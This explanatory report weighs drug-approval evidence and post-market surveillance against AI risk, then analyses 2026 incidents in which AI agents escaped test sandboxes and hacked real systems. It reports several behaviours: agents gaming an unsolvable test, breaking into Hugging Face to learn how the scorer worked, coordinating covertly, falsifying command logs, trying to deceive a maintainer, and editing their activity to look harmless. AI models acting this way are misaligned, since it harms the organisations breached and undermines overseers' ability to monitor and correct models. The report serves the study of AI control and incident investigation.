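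The drug must also stay the same. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010) requires companies to standardise a test drug's identity, strength, quality, purity and dosage form, because otherwise the results wouldn't apply to what patients later receive. The liquid sulfanilamide of 1937 contained the same active ingredient as the tablets, but the tablets' good record didn't apply to it because it used a new solvent. Human biology also changes very slowly, so a 1990 trial of a painkiller can still be a good guide to the drug. Antibiotics are an exception because bacteria evolve, so a drug that passed its trials can stop working. The FDA has had to write separate rules for medical software that developers change after approval, and FDA-style approval for AI models would face the same difficulty.

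### What a trial of 3,000 people misses

Suppose that 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none of them develops liver failure. By the rule of three, the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the drug actually causes liver failure in 1 person in 10,000, the chance of seeing no cases at all is

(1 − 0.0001)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

The trials would therefore miss the problem about three times out of four. If two million people later took the drug, about 200 would suffer liver failure. A trial would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and one case might not persuade anyone that the drug was to blame. The chance of missing the problem could be even higher, because half the people in a trial of 3,000 may be taking a placebo.

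Harms that resemble a common illness are harder to find, even when they affect many more people. Suppose 10 in 1,000 patients would have a heart attack in a year anyway, and a drug raises this to 15 in 1,000. The drug would then harm 50 times as many people as in the liver example. But in a one-year trial with 1,500 patients in each group, researchers would expect about 15 heart attacks on the placebo and 22 or 23 on the drug, and a gap that large often arises by chance. They would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

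Outside a trial, a doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller when an elderly patient has a heart attack. Thalidomide's harm was easier to detect because the birth defects it caused were otherwise so rare that a few cases in one town were alarming.

### How regulators look for harms after approval

Post-market surveillance is the search for harms from a drug after it has been approved and sold. The oldest method is to collect reports of suspected side effects. In the United States, doctors and patients can choose whether to report to the FDA, just as pilots can choose whether to report near misses to NASA, but companies must pass on the reports they receive. The reports don't show how many people took the drug, so the FDA can't calculate from them how often a harm occurs.

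Analysts can still check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Suppose that the FDA has 500 reports about a new drug, 20 of which mention liver failure, and a million reports about other drugs, 5,000 of which mention it. The reporting ratio is

(20 ÷ 500) ÷ (5,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = 0.04 ÷ 0.005 = 8

Analysts commonly look more closely at a ratio of 2 or more if there are at least three cases. If the 20 reports were about heart attacks, and these made up 3% of the reports about other drugs, the ratio would be only 1.3, so the same number of reports would probably attract no attention.

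In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that could detect harm from drugs without relying on someone to suspect a drug and report it. The system, called Sentinel, uses insurance and medical records covering more than 100 million people. Insurers and hospitals keep their own records, run the FDA's queries on them, and send back the totals. The agency can compare how often people on different drugs fall ill. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Insurance records showed that patients on dabigatran bled no more often than patients on warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors had probably stopped reporting bleeding from warfarin because they expected it. But Sentinel's comparisons aren't randomised, so a drug can look dangerous just because doctors give it to sicker people.

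If a drug is useful but dangerous, the FDA can restrict who gets it. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that only registered doctors prescribed it and that women who could become pregnant used contraception and had regular pregnancy tests. If the risks outweigh the benefits even with such limits, the company usually withdraws the drug voluntarily. The FDA can force a withdrawal, but that can take years. In 2020 it proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a large trial found no benefit, but it didn't complete the process until 2023.

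### Vioxx

The FDA approved rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Merck had designed the drug to relieve pain without causing the stomach ulcers and bleeding that older painkillers such as naproxen can cause. Some researchers already suspected that it might encourage blood clots, because it blocked a substance that discourages clotting but not one that promotes it.

In a trial called VIGOR, Merck compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx more than halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The *New England Journal of Medicine* article that reported the trial in November 2000 included only 17 of the 20. Merck later replied that the other three happened after the planned cut-off date for heart problems, which was a month before the one for stomach problems.

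Merck argued that naproxen was preventing heart attacks, as aspirin does, rather than Vioxx causing them. The trial had no placebo group, so its results couldn't settle the question, but they made Merck's explanation look strained. The heart attack rate was about five times as high on Vioxx as on naproxen, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.7 to 15. Even if the true ratio were only 1.7, naproxen would have to prevent about 40% of heart attacks to explain it, and aspirin generally prevents no more than about a third. A large pooled analysis in 2013 found that naproxen had little effect on heart attacks and strokes.

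Millions of people kept taking Vioxx during the more than a year that the FDA spent negotiating with Merck before the company added the VIGOR heart results to the label in April 2002. The agency could not order the change because Congress did not give it that power until 2007.

Merck learned that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes from APPROVe, a trial designed to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. This time Merck compared Vioxx with a placebo. Of the 1,287 patients on Vioxx, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

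In APPROVe, such events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. About half of the Vioxx patients who had one would therefore have had it without the drug, and no doctor could have told which patients those were. Researchers could detect the drug's effect only by comparing large groups, whereas crash investigators can often find the cause of a single accident.

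The same difference gives a rough estimate of the total harm. American pharmacies filled about 107 million Vioxx prescriptions. If each lasted 30 days, patients took the drug for about 8.8 million patient-years, and an extra 0.72 events per 100 patient-years comes to about 63,000 events. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues used the risks from Merck's trials to estimate in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. An earlier estimate by Graham, based on lower risks from patients' medical records, was about 28,000. Even that number of cases is far larger than the death toll of any air crash, though all these figures assume that patients took the pills they bought and that their risks resembled those of the people studied.

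Merck might have stopped selling the drug sooner. Peter Jüni and colleagues (2004), also in *The Lancet*, combined the results of earlier trials and concluded that the extra heart attacks were already apparent by the end of 2000. Merck objected that the analysis combined trials that used different comparison drugs. Still, the evidence justified a placebo-controlled trial of heart risk four years before the withdrawal, and Merck never completed one.

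### How often problems emerge after approval

A 2017 *JAMA* study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 32% had a significant safety problem over a typical follow-up of nearly 12 years, according to *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017). The researchers counted 61 new boxed warnings, 59 FDA safety announcements and 3 withdrawals. The FDA typically acted about four years after approval, according to Drug Discovery Trends' *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval*. One of the withdrawn drugs was Raptiva, a psoriasis treatment that increased the risk of a rare and fatal brain infection.

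The study is good evidence that approval leaves many safety problems undiscovered. It is weaker evidence that the FDA approves drugs carelessly, because 219 of the 222 drugs stayed on sale, most of the problems led only to better warnings, and stricter surveillance would have found more problems. Downing's team couldn't tell how many dangers remained undiscovered, but they found more problems among drugs that the FDA approved close to its decision deadline, which suggests that rushed reviewers may miss problems.

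### Deaths from waiting

Patients can also die while a drug that would have helped them is still being tested. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and only about 16 a year afterwards. The law was partly meant to keep useless drugs off the market, but even if a third of the earlier drugs were useless, about 27 useful ones a year had been introduced before the law, more than the total after it. Peltzman's critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also happened in other countries, so the law can't have caused all of it.

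In the early 1970s, British doctors were using several of the heart drugs called beta-blockers, while American doctors had almost none. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But in 1975 its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain because the drug had damaged some patients' eyes and caused a sometimes fatal scarring in the abdomen. Other beta-blockers turned out to be safe and prevented deaths after heart attacks, so many Americans probably died because of the delay, even though the FDA was right to be wary of practolol.

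Deaths that occur because a good drug arrives late put little pressure on a regulator. Families of people killed by a bad drug can name the drug, but patients who die waiting for a good one die of the disease they already had, and nobody can say which of them it would have saved.

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and reviews have become much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took at most about 56,000. Their estimate supports reviewing the same evidence sooner, but it doesn't show that companies should collect less of it.

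### Accelerated approval

The FDA has also accepted less evidence for drugs that treat serious diseases. It created accelerated approval in 1992 under pressure from people with AIDS. This lets a company sell a drug if it improves a measurement, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients do better. The trial of encainide and flecainide showed how badly such a measurement can mislead. People with a fatal disease may still reasonably accept that risk, since they could die waiting for proof.

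Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, studied the 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, or 69%. This figure is much higher than Downing's 32% partly because it includes ordinary additions to a label's list of warnings, which Downing's team left out. Counting only boxed warnings, safety announcements and safety withdrawals gives at most 12 of the 52, or 23%, though over a shorter period than Downing's. By April 2025 the FDA had converted 33 of the original approvals to traditional ones, and 11 had ended in withdrawal.

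The confirming trials are the weak point, because a company already selling a drug has little reason to finish them quickly. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm for Alzheimer's disease because it removed a protein from the brain, although almost all of the agency's outside advisers thought there was too little evidence of benefit. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024 without completing the confirming trial. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require such a trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

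### The FDA's changes in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA announced that it would give some companies vouchers for a decision within one or two months. In February 2026 it proposed a way to approve treatments tailored to very small numbers of people with a genetic disease. A large randomised trial is impossible with so few patients, so the FDA would rely heavily on knowing which gene is faulty and on evidence that the treatment corrects it. Knowledge of the mechanism would have to make up for the missing trial, which is the reverse of the usual position.

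A broader change came in the FDA's draft guide for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The agency has traditionally expected two convincing trials, and its *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2019) listed that option first. The new draft first lists one trial plus supporting evidence, such as successful trials of a closely related drug. The law has allowed this since 1997, but the FDA now presents it as a normal choice.

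The protection the second trial gives depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and a trial has a 90% chance of a positive result if the drug works and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't.

| Evidence required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | 90 | 22.5 | 1 in 5 |
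| Two independent trials | 81 | 0.6 | About 1 in 145 |

If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, a single trial would let through only about 1 ineffective drug for every 36 effective ones. The draft accounts for this by saying that the usual 2.5% standard may be too lenient for a single trial when researchers understand the disease and the drug poorly. A trial can justify approval without a known mechanism, but it needs to be more convincing. The draft also says that two identical trials can share a flaw, as two identical generators can, and that two different trials may be more persuasive.

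Dropping the second trial also means that fewer people are checked for side effects. If each trial gives the drug to 3,000 people and none of them suffers a particular harm, the upper limit on the rate of that harm is 1 in 2,000 with two trials and 1 in 1,000 with one. The FDA accepts that a trial large enough to prove that a drug works may be too small or too short to show that it is safe. It says it may ask for a bigger trial or an additional one.

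## Do AI failures stay small enough to recover from?

The FDA can accept some uncertainty when it approves a drug because it can still act if the drug later harms patients. Failures in aviation and nuclear power must also be survivable, but different things limit the damage in each.

| | Worst single event | Total harm before correction | Time to detection | Could people stop using it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
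| Airliners | 583 deaths when two Boeing 747s collided at Tenerife in 1977 | 346 deaths in two 737 MAX crashes | The crash is obvious at once; finding the cause took days for the MAX and months for the Comet | Yes, within hours of an order |
| Nuclear power | Chernobyl in 1986: about 30 deaths within months, with estimates of later cancer deaths from 4,000 to tens of thousands | Mostly from that one accident | Hours or days | Only partly: fuel stays hot after shutdown, and land can stay contaminated for decades |
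| Drugs | 105 deaths from one batch of products, the liquid sulfanilamide of 1937 | More than 10,000 birth defects from thalidomide; an estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease from Vioxx | About four years for thalidomide and five for Vioxx | Yes, within days or weeks |

Drug failures have done a lot of harm in total, but slowly enough for people to stop them. Patients fell ill one at a time while doctors and regulators kept working, and once a company withdrew the drug, hardly anyone else took it. A reactor accident, however, can do much of its damage before anyone can intervene. After all of these failures, the countries affected could still investigate what had happened.

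### A small risk, repeated

Suppose that each new frontier model carries a 1% chance of an unrecoverable loss, such as the death of everyone who might have corrected the mistake. The chance of getting through one release is 0.99, and the chance of getting through 70 is

0.99^70 ≈ 0.49

Five developers who each released four major models a year would reach 70 releases in three and a half years. They might learn a great deal from smaller failures, but the chance of getting through all 70 without an unrecoverable failure stays at 49% unless those lessons lower the 1% risk per release.

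For a 90% chance of getting through all 70 releases without a disaster, the risk per release would have to be about 0.15%, or 1 in 660. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is that low would take about 2,000 disaster-free releases.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but people who disagree about AI mostly disagree about whether it will rise or fall.

| Risk per release | Risk at the 70th release | Chance of getting through all 70 |
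|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 1% | 49% |
| Starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each time | 0.0007% | 90% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by a fiftieth each time | 3.9% | 22% |

If developers learn quickly, most of the danger comes in the first 20 releases. If capabilities grow faster than developers learn, even a slow rise in risk makes disaster likely.

The calculation also assumes that the releases are independent, which they probably aren't, because developers use similar methods. Suppose there is a 90% chance that those methods are safe and a 10% chance that every release carries a 10% risk of disaster. The first release still carries a 1% risk overall, but the chance of getting through all 70 without a disaster is now about 90%. Twenty releases without a disaster would also suggest that the methods are probably safe, and the risk from the next release would be only about 0.13%.

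But that reasoning works only if the danger was there from the beginning. If models can cause an unrecoverable loss only above a level of capability that no model has reached, surviving weaker models is little evidence about the risk above that level.

### Failures that leave no second chance

Yudkowsky calls crossing that level the first critical try. He expects it to reveal faults that weaker systems never show, and he expects some faults to return after a repair that seemed to work. He also thinks the first developer to reach that level can't simply wait, because several competitors would have the same capability about two years later.

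In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls learning by failure "iterative design". He argues that people will probably survive if it works for AI, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. A sudden jump in capability might leave no time for another attempt, and a deceptive system might hide its faults. The method can also fail without either, because training on human ratings rewards answers that look good to the rater. Developers who correct only the faults that raters notice will leave the rest in place.

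Wentworth's argument is about where researchers should put their effort. It could be right even if such failures were unlikely, so it doesn't establish how likely they are.

Some precautions could make the first serious failure worse. If a safeguard prevents minor failures but not major ones, the first failure anyone sees will involve a more powerful system. Wildavsky had a similar worry about industries that relied entirely on prevention and had no practice at recovering.

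### Can people avoid a critical try?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether there has to be a first critical try. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, he ties it to the first time AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage", which roughly means that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Until then, people are safe because AI systems can't take over, but after that, human safety depends on the systems not trying.

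Carlsmith thinks people should aim never to let a single AI system gain this advantage. They could do that by spreading power widely and keeping defences strong enough to stop any one system. But the defences may depend on AI. If only a very capable AI can catch a very capable AI hacker, people have to worry about the two working together. People could rely less on AI for defence, or deny AI systems the means to coordinate, but he doubts this would work against systems far more capable than people.

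AI systems might also disempower people without coordinating, if enough of them tried to gain power within a short period, such as during a war. If the attempts came six months apart, people would have a better chance of dealing with each one before the next.

If his advice worked, a serious failure could still do great damage, but people would be able to respond to it. He expects that ability to become hard to maintain as AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces, so the advice may only postpone the critical try.

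Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in conditions that are less dangerous but similar enough to learn from. So the disagreement with Yudkowsky is largely about whether weaker AI systems are similar enough to the dangerous ones, especially if an AI might work against attempts to discover its motives.

The Wright brothers learned from trials that were unlikely to kill them. The gliding pioneer Otto Lilienthal had lost control of his glider, fallen and broken his neck. In The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, describes how the brothers responded by deciding to work out control before adding an engine. They sometimes flew their gliders from the ground like kites, and when they flew in them they stayed low, over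 soft sand. Their rival Samuel Langley put power first, and his last machine crashed into the Potomac River.

The brothers also learned a lot without leaving the ground. They found that the published aerodynamic tables were wrong, so they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements. AI developers can similarly experiment on small models, plant faults to see whether their tests find them, and run models in sealed test environments.

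But engineers know fairly well how to apply measurements from a small wing to a large one, while nobody has an equally reliable way to predict from a small AI model whether a large one will deceive people. The Wrights also couldn't remove all the danger. In 1908 Orville crashed during a demonstration, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. Crawford doesn't claim that the Wrights' approach would transfer directly to AI.

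Developers may be able to catch a misaligned model before it does serious damage, even if they can't reliably build an aligned one. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* recommends making this a top priority for early systems with broadly human-like abilities. But in 2026, people were often slow to notice problems.

### The incidents of 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It broke into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

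Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed the Australian agency in charge of Medicare. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would also ask why the government's systems had missed the breach.

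Anthropic started checking its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet.

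In the most serious case, they took login credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. The earliest breaches dated from April. Anthropic found them all within two days of starting to look, on 23 and 24 July, and notified the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed a breach.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered its own incident much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most were part of one agent's long effort to complete its task rather than separate incidents. At worst, that agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive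 the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first security alert, and its investigation found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber-misuse filters, so the 10 runs in 122 don't indicate how often models sold to the public would behave this way.

People outside the major laboratories can cause such incidents too. In October an AI tool that a security researcher was testing broke into the American software company WorkOS, apparently by accident, and copied customers' contact details and correspondence. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that WorkOS took five days to notice, and that the tool had finished copying by then.

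### Does surviving small failures show that large ones are survivable?

The incidents give optimists some support. None of the four is known to have killed anyone, and companies learned from one another's failures. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found breaches that neither it nor the affected organisations had known about. The nuclear industry did worse before Three Mile Island, when Babcock & Wilcox never passed its engineer's warning to the plants. After the AI incidents, AISI began adding monitoring that can block unsanctioned actions as they happen. Anthropic reports that the newest of its three models stopped when it identified its target as real, while the oldest carried on. This may be a sign of progress, though the company cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled experiment.

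But people who expect an unrecoverable failure later would also expect small, survivable ones first, so the incidents do little to settle which side is right about much more capable systems. It would be more informative to know whether people are getting better at detecting and containing failures as fast as models are becoming more capable.

The evidence so far is not very reassuring. OpenAI and Anthropic found the breaches weeks or months late, by reviewing old records. The damage also stayed small largely because the agents were trying to complete a task, and causing more harm wouldn't have helped. An agent trying to cause damage could have used those weeks to do it. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It also acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and hadn't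 reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. The risk per try can therefore rise even when nobody changes the rules.

AISI's tests also produced a mild example of the coordination that Carlsmith wants to prevent. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. The agents were still very far from being able to take over anything.

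Companies may have had many more near misses than they have described. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the company had lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). If that proves true, OpenAI had many chances to learn from small failures but didn't learn enough to prevent a larger one.

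### Withdrawing a model

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can withdraw it from every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began reversing it three days later. But withdrawing a model prevents only future harm, and somebody has to notice the problem first. Withdrawal also becomes harder if hospitals or banks depend on the model.

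Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can delete only its own copy. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had leaked the weights. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to several of Meta's models for less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023).

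Publishing a model's weights helps people learn from failures, because outside researchers can study the model without the developer's permission. But if they find a serious danger, nobody can remove the model from use. Publishing the weights therefore needs stronger evidence of safety than offering the same model as a hosted service. A hosted model can also become impossible to withdraw if someone steals its weights.

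Withdrawing a model from public use wouldn't have prevented the laboratories' incidents in 2026, because the agents were being tested or used internally. Approval before public release would also have come too late. Developers and testers need to limit the damage a model can do during testing, just as the Wrights limited the damage from a crash by flying low over sand.

### Cyberattacks, pathogens and loss of control

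People have recovered from many cyberattacks. The 2017 NotPetya attack did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate, and the affected companies rebuilt their systems. In November 2026 Google reported what was probably the first fully automated cyberattack, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026). Russian-speaking hackers had used AI agents to attack French media, entertainment and education websites.

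Defenders can often find out how an attack worked and fix the weakness it exploited, and developers can cut attackers off from hosted models. Learning from failure should therefore work for most AI-assisted cyberattacks, if defenders detect them soon enough. It would work much less well if an attack disabled electricity and communications across many countries at once, because people would need both to recover.

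Biological misuse is more dangerous because a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after its release. Withdrawing the AI model that helped someone make it wouldn't slow the outbreak. As an indication of how much harm a pandemic can do, the World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. There are also few smaller failures to learn from, because biological attacks have been rare and someone who tries to make a weapon and fails has no reason to report it.

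Relying mainly on prior certification makes sense here. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, though it hadn't established that the model could. Publishing the weights of a model with that ability would be especially hard to justify, because one malicious user among millions might be enough to start a pandemic.

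Loss of control could be as recoverable as the incidents of 2026 or as final as the failure Yudkowsky expects. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Nobody has yet shown that agents can do this. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). That would be at least 20 times the cost of NotPetya. People could probably still recover if they cleared the agents off the affected computers.

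Unlike a drug or an aircraft, an AI system might resist being withdrawn from use. When someone publicly challenged the agent in AISI's most serious case, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but AISI could still switch it off. If a more capable system hid its behaviour for longer and kept copies running on computers its developer couldn't reach, people might discover the failure only when they could no longer stop it. They would need good evidence that such a system was safe before running it, and would have to gather that evidence from weaker systems they could still switch off.

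## Can causes be found and tests trusted in AI?

People can gather evidence about an AI system by investigating its failures or by testing it before use. Aviation relies heavily on investigating failures. For example, nobody could build a safe Comet airliner until investigators knew why earlier ones had broken up. Drug regulators mostly don't need to know causes, because their trials are representative of real use. An AI developer who could explain a failure would know what to repair, and could then check the repair if representative tests were available.

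### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest AI has come to a crash investigation. To measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with the usual filters against cyber misuse switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages through a service that supplied them with software. Agents then reached the internet, found Hugging Face login credentials that people had accidentally exposed there, and broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July.

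Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account. METR and Redwood Research, two American non-profits that study risks from AI, published a 91-page one the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually open about the investigators' access. They had much less power than the NTSB has after an air crash.

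| | NTSB after a crash | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | The NTSB | OpenAI, by agreement with them | OpenAI |
| Main evidence | Wreckage, recorders, company records and witnesses, with the power to issue subpoenas | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, all supplied by OpenAI | Its own computer systems and the records of millions of runs |
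| Could they examine how the product was made? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who controlled the report | The NTSB | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information | OpenAI |

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data, and they revised their conclusions substantially. By the end, their data covered a little over 90% of what the agents had done on the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

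Agents had falsified some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, the log showed a different command from the one the computer ran. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. Air crash investigators can lose a flight recorder's data in the crash, but they don't have to check whether the aircraft's own systems falsified it.

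The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse most of it. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found mistakes in the agents' analysis, suspected there were more, and couldn't rule out that some of it was deliberately misleading.

### What caused it

The investigators could still explain fairly well what the agents were trying to do. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

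(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The agents had worked out how to generate the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their logs and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer never checked the logs, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers. An employee who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation gave a consistent account, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

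It is harder to explain why the models responded to impossible tasks by breaking rules. OpenAI went back through its training records and found that it had been rewarding similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the exercise, copied the original and was rewarded. During one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply.

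This explanation matters most for future models, and the outside investigators couldn't check it. Training was outside their scope, and OpenAI removed some details about how the main model had been trained. The investigators couldn't run that model either, because OpenAI had locked it away. METR now wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be allowed to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

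Two pieces of outside evidence do support OpenAI's explanation. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors noticed that an agent got the same failing score whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating, as Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports. Suppose that success scores 1, failure scores 0, and cheating succeeds with probability *p*. An agent that cheats can then expect a score of *p*, which is always better than 0. If getting caught costs *c*, the expected score is

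*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

and cheating stops paying only when *c* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). If 1 attempt in 10 succeeds, a penalty of just over 1/9 is enough. If 9 in 10 succeed, the penalty has to be more than 9. If developers score training exercises as OpenAI scored this test, models will learn that cheating is worth a try.

The other evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, including by attacking systems outside its task. The experiment shows only that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, much as testing a Comet in a water tank showed only what could happen to the aircraft. People still depend on OpenAI's reading of its own records for evidence that rewarded cheating did produce such behaviour at OpenAI.

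OpenAI also had organisational problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the same cyber test but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken control of the software service. They rebuilt it, blocked the route they had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents had a new message board. Similarly, the committee investigating the first Comet crash had modified the aircraft and let it fly again before anyone knew the cause.

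The managers responsible for security incidents hadn't understood what the message board meant, although others in the company had seen it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents generally come from a combination of conditions, many of them organisational, and that AI developers pay too much attention to individual technical faults. That seems right here, because solvable tasks, different training or a better response to the June alert might each have prevented the attack. Correcting only one of these problems would leave the others to contribute to another incident.

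### The repairs, and the escape in September

OpenAI stopped running the main model and its derivatives in July. It then restricted network access, strengthened the isolation of risky tests, and began using other models to monitor agents' reasoning and actions during training and evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the work if the monitors raise a severe alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI also said it would do more to discourage cheating during training. AI has no equivalent of an airworthiness directive that would require other developers to make the same changes.

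The first real test of these repairs came on 20 September, when a model in training got through a badly configured network control and reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to them.

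So OpenAI had learned to detect an escape much faster, but it still hadn't learned to prevent one or to train a model that wouldn't attempt one. It stopped the run and then paused training of its most capable models, which suggests that it didn't consider fast detection sufficient.

### What AI incident databases record

Most AI failures are never investigated. The AI Incident Database, which its founder modelled on aviation's records, relies on news stories that members of the public submit and editors check. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied all 962 incidents the database held in March 2025 and 4,743 related reports. The incidents range from Tesla crashes and deepfake scams to a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders.

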